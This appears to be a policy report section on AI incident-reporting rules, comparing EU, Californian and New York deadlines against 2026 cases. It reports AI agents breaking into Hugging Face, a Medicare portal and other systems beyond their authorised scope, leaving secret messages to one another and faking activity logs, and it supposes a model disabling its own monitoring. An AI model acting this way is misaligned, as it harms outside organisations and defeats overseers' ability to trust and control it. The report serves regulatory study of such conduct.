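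The vehicle order avoids questions about cause, but its approach is harder to copy. It works because crashes are fairly rare and the system is either on or off shortly beforehand. Suppose a law required a report whenever a patient died within a day of an AI triage decision. If the system assessed two million emergency patients a year and 1% of them died within a day, the provider would have to file 20,000 reports, most of them about people whom no software could have saved. For uses like this, the trigger needs to be a malfunction, such as an override failure, rather than any bad outcome while the system was running.

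A regulator could require a discrimination report whenever a recruitment system's selection rate for one group fell below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. US employment regulators have long used this ratio as a rule of thumb for which selection rates deserve scrutiny. The ratio would not prove that the system was unlawful, and a company that did not record applicants' ethnicity could not calculate it. But unlike the phrase "widespread infringement", it would give the provider a definite date on which to report.

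Incidents are hardest to define this way when nothing has visibly gone wrong. A model that deceives its developer may leave ordinary-looking logs, and a conversation that helps someone design a pathogen may resemble a biology lesson. A test score could trigger a report of a dangerous ability, but only if someone has thought to test for that ability.

Many AI events also leave no record outside the company. An amputation creates a hospital file and a crash usually creates a police report, so a regulator can look for cases that nobody reported. Even with such records, OSHA estimated that half the cases went unreported. If the only evidence of a lockout is in the developer's logs, the regulator can check whether one occurred only if it has the right to inspect those logs and the developer is barred from deleting them.

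No list of reportable events will be complete. The nuclear rule addresses this by requiring a plant to report immediately any plant behaviour "that is not understood" during an event. This clause applies only after some other trigger has already required a call. Without that limit, a similar rule for frontier models would produce far too many reports, because developers see behaviour they cannot explain all the time.

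## How the AI incidents of 2026 fit the tiers

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers or used live websites they were not meant to touch, mostly during tests. The evidence is mainly in the developers' own logs, and the developers have published only some of the dates that a reporting deadline depends on. None of the incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so they are test cases for the cyberattack tiers and the definitions of a reportable incident, but not for the tiers covering deaths or imminent danger.

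### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena report that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased OpenAI model. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

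| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity |
| Probably 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face reports the intrusion to law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
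| 2 August | The Commission gains powers to investigate and fine model developers |
| 10 August | Californian officials say the breach was below the state's threshold |
| Late August | Outside investigators publish their report |
| By 14 October | The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |

The date of the break-in is an inference. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents made tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and 11–12 July was the last weekend before Hugging Face's announcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that by the time of the announcement, Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

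The date of OpenAI's notice to the EU is not public. Reuters journalist Foo (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. That puts OpenAI's notice no later than 21 July. The notice may have been only an informal briefing, because the official added that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up formally. By September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* was describing the breach as one OpenAI had reported to the AI Office.

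The date OpenAI recognised the attackers as its own agents is also missing, and it is more important. The outside investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, could have helped establish it. But they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company had investigated and handled the incident, and they looked only at 26 June to 13 July. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

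### The deadlines for that breach

The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule, assuming OpenAI recognised the agents as its own either on 12 July, at the end of the weekend when the attack probably happened, or not until 21 July, when it made its announcement.

| Rule | Did it cover the breach? | Due if OpenAI knew on 12 July | Due if OpenAI knew on 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|
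| EU Code of Practice, 5 days | Probably | 17 July | 26 July |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | No | – | – |
| California's SB 53, 15 days | No, according to state officials | 27 July | 5 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, 72 hours | Not yet in force; same definition as SB 53 | 15 July | 24 July |
| State 24-hour rule | No | – | – |

A notice on 21 July would have met the Code's five-day limit if OpenAI recognised its agents on or after 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the breach. If OpenAI already knew on 12 July, the notice would have been four days late.

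The irregular activity in May could not have started the reporting period for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened two months later. The Code counts from the day a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. But the activity could have been part of other incidents. OpenAI's agents also occupied a German wiki and targeted a software registry that spring, so the reporting period for one of those might have started then.

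Article 73 is easy to rule out, because it covers high-risk AI systems and had not started to apply in July.

### Whether the EU duty applied

OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, which committed it to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 of the Act also required a report.

Part of the disagreement concerns the Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks this exemption probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI has said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, which strengthens his argument.

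The stronger reply is that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that it was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. A weaker reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on a real company's servers. That phrase most naturally describes a test that a company plans to run in the real world, and OpenAI had planned a closed one.

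The other part concerns harm. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that the breach did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. On a strict reading of the Act's list, it was therefore not a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

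Bastians and Herbosch nevertheless concluded in October that the breach was reportable. Fischer and Presta cite the same article to suggest that the definition arguably would not cover it. The case for a duty to report seems slightly stronger, given the Commission's guidelines and the fact that the test included a model already on the market. But that case depends heavily on the released model. If OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, the duty to report could have been much more doubtful, even with identical damage to Hugging Face.

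The Commission has treated the matter as within its remit. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, which is a criticism more of the report's content than of its timing. The Commission could not have punished a late or insufficient report in July, because its powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on model developers began only on 2 August, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

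### Why California found its threshold unmet

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The definition of a critical safety incident supports that answer. The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so it could qualify only under the category for deceptive models. That category requires a model to deceive outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

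Arnold and Llerena considered these conditions in July. They thought the agents arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the deception condition. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen answers, but they might just have tried every available way to complete the task, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether they had tried to hide what they did.

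Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, the investigators' August report described agents that left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had answered about two weeks before the report appeared.

The condition on catastrophic risk is harder to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that a model able to hack without human help could do more damage, but they say the same of most improvements in AI. They consider a breach with limited losses and no injuries too remote from the mass harm described in the law. But hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company they had not been told to attack looks like the warning sign this category was meant to catch. A developer could defend either reading, and the law does not require developers to report when in doubt.

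The July 2025 version of SB 53 had no catastrophic risk condition in its deception category, so evidence of faked logs might have been enough to qualify. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would also have covered the breach.

If the RAISE Act had been in force, it would have given the same result in New York because it uses California's definition. Its shorter deadline would have mattered only if the breach had qualified. The 24-hour rule would not have applied in any state because nobody faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

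Older American rules did not fill the gap. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data (Merken and Scarcella), but Fischer and Presta report that most of the known attacks by AI agents exposed no such data.

California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

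### The RubyGems episode and the German wiki

Outside security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

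A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv published this on 18 September, at least 110 days after the episode.

That delay isn't necessarily a missed deadline. If the agents did only what OpenAI describes, there was no breach to report. If they tried to exploit the flaw and failed, the event was closer to a near miss, which has no deadline of its own under the Code. Only a successful and serious intrusion would clearly have triggered the five-day deadline, and the published accounts don't show that one occurred.

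OpenAI agents occupied the dormant German wiki for about two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. When OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, its leaders had known about it for weeks, longer than the Code's five-day deadline. But TNW notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is again hard to say which deadline could have applied.

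Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) and TNW both say the Commission announced on 7 September that it had received a formal report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident, and linked that claim to its own coverage of the same Commission remarks.

The answer would help show how OpenAI reads the law. Euractiv infers from the missing reports that the company may interpret "serious incident" narrowly. Hennis accepts that OpenAI did file a report about the wiki, but suggests that the company reported an event below the legal threshold because it had just promised to disclose more.

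### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then notified the government by email to a general public inbox. The notification came in September, which puts the discovery in about August, so the breach had probably gone unnoticed for one to three months.

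OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Reporting laws allow incomplete first reports to prevent this kind of delay, because a company that must send a short notice within five or fifteen days cannot wait for its investigation to finish.

However, no such deadline clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, whose portal its agent had entered. If the breach was serious enough for the Code's cyber tier, OpenAI had five days to report it to the AI Office in Brussels. California, New York and Illinois would not have required a report because nobody was hurt, and their ordinary reports go to state offices.

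A fast report also needs a suitable recipient. An urgent message that reaches the public inbox within the hour achieves little if it then waits in a queue of general enquiries.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model used the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

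The public disclosure came at least a month after the last applications and more than four months after the first. Hoefer does not say when Anthropic discovered the applications, so it is impossible to tell how much of this time the company spent investigating rather than unaware of them.

No existing tier fits the visa applications. They caused none of the harms on the EU's list and involved no break-in, so even the Code's cyber tier is a poor match. The state definitions fit even less well. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a "control incident" under the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026.

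Hoefer gives separate dates for the detection and reporting of another incident. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October. Officers could have spent time on the tip or questioned an innocent person.

Anthropic took at least seven weeks to notice the tip, then less than three weeks to notify the police. Even if it had called the police within an hour of noticing, the warning would have come at least seven weeks after the tip. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because a false tip that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident.

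### Elapsed times and deadlines

The table compares the known dates with the closest deadline. It also includes two sets of break-ins about which less is known. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

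| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Authority told | Made public | From event to authority | Closest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Probably 11–12 July | Unknown; by 21 July | EU, by 21 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | 10 days at most | 5 days from knowledge |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Unknown; weeks before 5 September | EU; accounts conflict | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Unknown | None clear |
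| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unknown | No formal EU report by 18 September | 11 September | At least 110 days without a report | None clear |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | About August | Australia, September | September | 2–4 months | 5 days, to the EU only |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unknown | US government, date unknown | October | Unknown | None |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Police, early October | October | 2–3 months | None |
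| Three companies (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | EU, by 30 July | 30 July | Unknown | 5 days from knowledge |
| Three companies (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly two months later | Unknown | 5 days from knowledge |

The five-day entries assume that the Code covers the breach and that the breach was serious.

The length of the deadline matters most clearly in the Medicare case. OpenAI knew about the breach, waited a month and later admitted that it should have spoken sooner. A five-day limit for notifying the Australian government would have brought the warning about 25 days earlier. But Australia lacked such a notice mainly because OpenAI owed the duty to report to somebody else, and a shorter limit in EU or California law would not have changed that.

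In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI may have met the deadline or missed it by a few days. The difference probably had little effect on the emergency, because Hugging Face had already contained the attack and contacted law enforcement by 16 July. An earlier report from OpenAI could still have told Hugging Face and the police whose agents were behind the attack, which they didn't know. This would have been most useful if the agents had also entered systems where nobody had noticed them.

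In the United States, the definitions were a larger obstacle to reporting than the deadlines. Fischer and Presta found no AI breakout that clearly met the state threshold by the end of November. Cutting the deadline from fifteen days to 72 hours, as New York and Illinois have done, makes no difference if an incident is not reportable. A shorter deadline would also make no difference for the visa applications in the EU, and probably none for the wiki.

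Late detection accounts for most of the known delay in the police case and probably for much of it in the Medicare case. Outside researchers brought the wiki and RubyGems incidents to light, while Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. TNW criticises the EU's reporting rules for relying on developers to spot their own incidents. Commission officials told journalists on 31 July that the incidents showed the importance of monitoring by developers.

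Monitoring at this scale is difficult. Küsters distinguishes between detecting misconduct in one agent's work record and having an alarm that works across millions of them. A developer may therefore hold clear evidence of an incident for weeks before anyone reads it, and most deadlines start only once somebody knows about the incident. Article 55 puts some pressure on providers to look, because it requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, in the wording quoted by act legal.

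These cases include only incidents that a developer, a victim or a researcher noticed and made public, so they are not a representative sample. OpenAI's openness after July may make its record look worse than that of a company that has disclosed nothing. The table would omit any incidents that developers discovered and kept quiet, and a binding deadline might matter most for those.

An event-based trigger could have avoided some of the disputes over definitions, because nobody would have had to decide whether the harm was serious. A rule requiring a report whenever an agent enters a computer system outside its authorised list would cover the breaches at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It would also cover the visa applications if the list included websites. But if the deadline ran from when a person at the company learned of the entry, the false police tip would still have gone unreported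 until late September. If it ran from the entry itself, as most nuclear deadlines do, Anthropic would have been in breach before it knew about the entry.

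## Who decides which tier applies

Under all the current AI laws, the company decides whether an incident is reportable, which tier it belongs in and when the reporting period began. After each of the AI incidents of 2026, for example, the developer had to decide for itself whether the law required a report. An authority can disagree only once it learns of the incident, from the company or from someone else.

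In the ambulance case, a handful of engineers, lawyers and managers would have to decide which tier applied on a Monday morning. If they concluded that the software had not caused the man's death, they would file nothing, and the state laws would not require them to tell anyone they had considered it. If they concluded that callers in the other four cities were safe, the 24-hour deadline would not apply. The ambulance service might alert an EU authority, but an official would probably not see the company's reasoning for weeks.

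In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the July breach at Hugging Face, and by 2 October he had served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2026). He sued the company in November, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the breach (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). That argument concerns security, so the case may never settle whether OpenAI should have filed a report. In the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026).

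### Why companies classify first

The company usually has the facts. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI held the logs that could show whose agents were responsible. The company's engineers can also start assessing the incident immediately, while an official would first have to learn how the system works. The penalty for failing to report also gives the company some reason to take the decision seriously.

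Nuclear operators, device manufacturers, drug trial sponsors and banks also make the first classification, though nuclear regulators approve the emergency classes beforehand. It would be odd for officials to make the first classification for AI, because they have less experience with the technology than regulators in those older industries have with theirs. It is harder to decide what should constrain the company's decision.

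In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend dividing the management of AI risk between companies and the state. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management but has them disclose the evidence behind it, and officials then check their claims. Singer and colleagues think this produces evidence about AI risks without committing the state too early to rules that may not work. They say the triage of incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years, and they want the state to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Their summary does not propose a new deadline.

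John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute takes a similar position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That reasoning favours letting developers interpret broad definitions rather than giving them detailed instructions for every kind of incident.

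### What a company gains from a slower tier

A slower tier gives a company time to repair the fault, consult lawyers and prepare a statement before anyone asks questions. If the company decides that an incident is not reportable, it may avoid the questions altogether. The delay mostly harms other people, such as patients, customers or the next company an agent attacks.

A company can also postpone the deadlines by investigating slowly, because they start when it learns of an incident. If it doesn't investigate, they may never start. The same weakness affects the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Institute for Law and AI points out that developers only have to summarise the assessments they choose to carry out, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. The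 rule reproduced on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also lets a developer set its own reasonable schedule for sending the summaries.

Even an honest company may choose the wrong tier, because some of the tests are hard to apply. The hardest is California's condition that a model's deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the institute criticises for this reason.

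Suppose a developer discovers that a model has disabled its own monitoring. The developer's staff put the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at one in 10,000 before the incident and one in 5,000 afterwards. The estimated risk has doubled, but either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the law doesn't specify whether a doubling from such a low level is material. It is also unclear what the developer should compare the new risk with. If the model could always have disabled its monitoring, the incident may have revealed an existing risk without increasing it. Two careful companies could study the same logs for fifteen days and still reach opposite answers, and New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours.

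A vague test helps a dishonest company too, because it can pick the convenient answer and defend it later as a reasonable one.

### Whether the penalties outweigh the gain

California's penalty applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general enforces it, according to the law firm Sidley's copy of the bill. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

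The position is less clear for high-risk systems in the EU. Article 99 of the AI Act also sets a maximum fine of 3% or €15 million for breaches of certain duties. Article 73 is not among them, but the duty to run a quality management system is, and that system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider without these procedures could therefore face the maximum fine. If a provider has good procedures but files late, the penalty seems to depend on national law.

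Whether these amounts deter a company depends on how likely it is to pay them. An authority first has to learn of the incident and then prove that the company should have reported it. The expected fine is therefore

chance of discovery × chance of proof × fine

Suppose a company has annual revenue of $1 billion, a euro is worth a dollar, and the authority has a 50% chance of learning about an incident that the company hid. Suppose also that the chance of proving the violation is 20% if the legal test is vague and 90% if it depends on an observable event. These probabilities are invented, and the table assumes that the authority always imposes the maximum penalty.

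| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine, vague test | Expected fine, observable event |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | $450,000 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 | $1.35 million |
| EU, general-purpose models | €30 million | €3 million | €13.5 million |

If reporting the incident would cost the company $2 million in lost sales and legal fees, California's maximum fine of $1 million, which the company earns in about nine hours, could not deter it from hiding the incident, even if it were certain to be caught and the violation certain to be proved. The EU's fine would exceed the $2 million saved by hiding it, even under the vague test. Courts and regulators rarely impose the maximum, however, so the real figures would be lower.

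Classifying an incident in too low a tier usually brings a smaller gain than hiding it, because it only delays the report. If a two-week delay were worth $200,000, California's expected fine would be too low to deter it under the vague test but high enough under the observable one. Clearer definitions could therefore improve deterrence without a higher fine. The vehicle rules instead impose penalties that grow with each day of delay, which California's clause does not clearly allow.

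A company that hides an incident also risks lawsuits, angry customers and harsher laws if the truth comes out. For a well-known developer, these risks probably matter more than a $1 million fine. But they can also deter reporting, since a report may have the same consequences. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, and California sued it within four months.

### A list of observable events

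The Institute for Law and AI would remove much of the judgement from California's definition. Under its proposal, a developer would have to report four kinds of event whenever they occurred, even if nobody came to harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or changes to or theft of those weights
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously
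- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

Deaths, serious injuries and substantial property damage would also count if a model materially contributed to them in one of the areas of catastrophic risk. Logs can show whether an agent entered another company's server, but not whether the risk of catastrophe increased.

The list would also change which incidents must be reported. SB 53 covers only those that involve a frontier model. Public data do not show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was trained with enough computing power to count as one. OpenAI knows, so it can tell more easily than the state whether the law covers the breach at all. The institute would make frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, whatever their size.

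The list works best for break-ins and stolen weights. Some of the other events are harder to observe than they look. A model that ignores a minor instruction and a model that switches off its monitor have both, in a sense, got around a control. It can also take weeks to determine whether a model "materially contributed" to a death.

Bailey's objection to prescriptive rules is more basic. AI may cause harm in ways nobody thought to list, and a company might treat the list as a checklist and ignore everything else. The institute responds with a catch-all that would also require developers to report near misses and any other incident that, in their own opinion, bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. Because the duty depends on what the developer actually believes, an honest mistake would not break the law. A company could try to avoid forming an opinion, so the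 institute would also require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

This list determines whether an incident is reportable, but the developer would still have to choose between California's two tiers, because the 24-hour deadline would depend on whether the developer recognised an imminent danger. A legislature could also give each event its own deadline, as the nuclear emergency classes do. If every theft of model weights belonged in the 24-hour tier, the developer would only have to notice the theft to know which deadline applied.

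### Letting the authority change the categories

A list of critical safety incidents is easier to defend if someone can update it. According to the text at Counsel Stack, OES can already adopt regulations that accept equivalent federal reporting rules. The institute also wants OES to be able to designate new kinds of critical safety incident, so that California would not need a new statute each time AI developers encountered an unfamiliar failure.

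The legislative route can be slow. The Hugging Face breach exposed the gap in California's definition in July 2026. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, asked for advice on extending the definition to a range of loss-of-control incidents. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. Even if he does, the gap will have lasted at least six months.

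Letting officials add new categories of incident would allow them to reopen a political settlement. Legislators narrowed SB 53's definition partly to answer the bill's opponents, after a bitter dispute over the earlier SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened in that dispute, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Companies could reasonably complain if an agency restored by regulation what the legislature had removed. The statute could address this by limiting new categories to certain risks and applying them only to later incidents.

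An authority could also have the power to reclassify an individual incident. The first deadline has usually passed by the time the authority reads a report, so moving the incident to a faster tier would mainly affect what happens next. The authority could then demand daily updates or tell the company to warn its customers. European device regulators already have a related power to require a report that the manufacturer thinks unnecessary.

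But an official who has only the short description that California requires would often be guessing if they overruled a company. SB 53 doesn't let OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, the institute notes. The institute proposes letting OES compel records and testimony, set questions for the developer to investigate, and bring in outside experts to examine the systems. Developers would also have to preserve evidence for five years.

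### Reports from deployers, victims, staff and the public

An authority can also learn of an incident from someone other than the developer. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, based on systems in other sectors. Wei and Heim similarly say that users and victims should be able to report incidents.

Outside reports make it riskier for a company to hide an incident. In the invented example, raising the chance of discovery from 50% to 75% would increase every expected fine by half. Outsiders also notice things that companies miss, as they did with the German wiki and RubyGems.

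But outsiders tend to see the harm and not its cause. A patient's family may blame the software for a nurse's mistake, and a company under attack may not know which developer's agents are inside its network. GovAI recommends more reliable attribution of AI agents, which would help victims complain to the right developer. It would not help when people misunderstand what went wrong, and a popular consumer product could generate thousands of such complaints.

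The authority could forward a credible outside complaint to the developer and require it to say within two or three days whether the incident was reportable and in which tier, so the complaint itself would not have to settle the classification. The developer could not later claim it had never heard of the incident. In the three states, where a customer's knowledge does not start any deadline, a forwarded complaint would also establish a clear date when the developer became aware. Officials would still have to filter out weak complaints first.

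Employees can judge whether an incident is in the right tier better than most outsiders because they can read the logs. California's whistleblower protection covers only certain safety staff and requires a specific and substantial danger, so it may not protect an engineer who believes that managers have chosen the wrong tier. Extending it to such disagreements would add little burden. Some employees would misuse the protection or be mistaken, but one complaint from inside a laboratory would give an official much more information than a hundred from the public.

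### Independent verifiers

A verifier would have an employee's access and an outsider's independence. California's September executive order asked officials to assess whether large developers should have independent verification organisations in their laboratories to carry out periodic audits and evaluations.

The state's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it after consulting OES and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and use. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.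 The announcement does not mention new deadlines or assign verifiers to classify incidents.

A verifier with access to the logs could give a second opinion on difficult cases or review a developer's past decisions. To make such reviews possible, the law would have to require developers to record every incident they considered and why they chose its tier. If a developer put five incidents in the wrong tier in one year and a verifier checked a random fifth of its decisions, the chance of finding at least one of the five would be about 67%. This assumes that the developer recorded all five and that the verifier recognises a mistake.

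Money and access can compromise a verifier's independence. A company that can choose its own verifier will prefer a lenient one, and it can steer an investigation by setting its scope. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had handled the incident, which a check on classification would need to cover. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The authority could then set the scope, but someone would first have to decide which incidents were serious enough.

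Verification also takes time to set up. California has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and it has set a date of 1 December 2027 for work on a separate system for AI auditors. Illinois's new law already requires independent audits, and Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes the state as the only US jurisdiction to do so. An occasional audit cannot help a company decide within 24 hours, but it could make managers more careful if they knew that someone would later read their reasons.

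### Sending doubtful cases to the faster tier

A simpler reform would leave the decision with the company but require it to use the faster tier unless it could rule that tier out within a few hours. Device manufacturers in the EU already follow a similar rule, which requires them to report on time even when they are unsure whether an incident is reportable.

This default makes sense because a missed emergency usually does much more damage than a false alarm. It would also weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because unanswered questions would lead to an earlier deadline instead of a later one.

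Officials could receive more reports than they can handle, as cancer drug regulators nearly did. For frontier models, the numbers look manageable. If ten developers each sent one doubtful notice every day, the authority would receive 3,650 a year, just over half the number of five-day crash reports that the US road safety agency expects. The developers might also pay for the staff to read them. KPMG's comparison of the state laws lists a fee that charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act. The objection is much stronger for Article 73, which will eventually cover far more companies.

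A local police force could do little with a daily message about a model's puzzling behaviour, so doubtful cases should go to OES or another office with technical staff. Companies would also need a quick way to withdraw a notice once they had ruled out the danger, or the office would keep working on incidents that were already over.

### Protecting companies that report early

GovAI proposes piloting safe harbor arrangements, which would give companies that report incidents some protection from sanctions, to encourage candid, early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already argued that developers hold back information when sharing it could increase their legal exposure, and that protection from liability could overcome their reluctance. It also suggested that developers joining a voluntary reporting scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if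 they took part in good faith.

For the EU, Bastians and Herbosch point to aviation, where such a protection exists. They also suggest a softer version that would not need new legislation. The AI Office could issue guidance promising to treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and to focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. The Code of Practice already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that doesn't stop an authority from using the reported facts.

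With a safe harbor, a company unsure which tier applies could file early without worrying that its report would later be used against it. But a careless developer could also cause serious harm and escape the consequences by reporting it promptly, and victims would have good reason to object to that.

A narrower protection would avoid most of this problem. The law could excuse honest mistakes in the report and in the choice of tier, while leaving the company fully liable for the harm. It could also exclude companies that delayed or left out important facts. In California, this protection would be worth little, because the fine it removes is at most $1 million and the attorney general could still sue over the incident. A protection strong enough to change a large developer's behaviour would have to limit those larger claims, which is much harder to justify. In the EU, where a fine can reach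 3% of turnover, even a narrow protection would be valuable. A pilot would show whether companies reported sooner.

### The companies' own proposals

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). But in August 2026, a month after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

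Bastians and Herbosch report that OpenAI has also published a framework for disclosing incidents voluntarily and called for common global standards. They welcome this but doubt that it is enough. Other developers may be less willing to share, and a company can change its mind when disclosure becomes awkward or helps a competitor. A voluntary framework also lets the company decide which incidents to disclose, so it does little to reduce the incentive to under-classify.

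The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the details of its use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* for giving the right people timely notice of actionable information. Such an arrangement could spread a warning faster than a state office would, but the public cannot check what the companies left out.

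According to Fischer and Presta, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord might add a check on the companies' decisions, depending on who does the audits and whether they cover incidents a company chose not to report.

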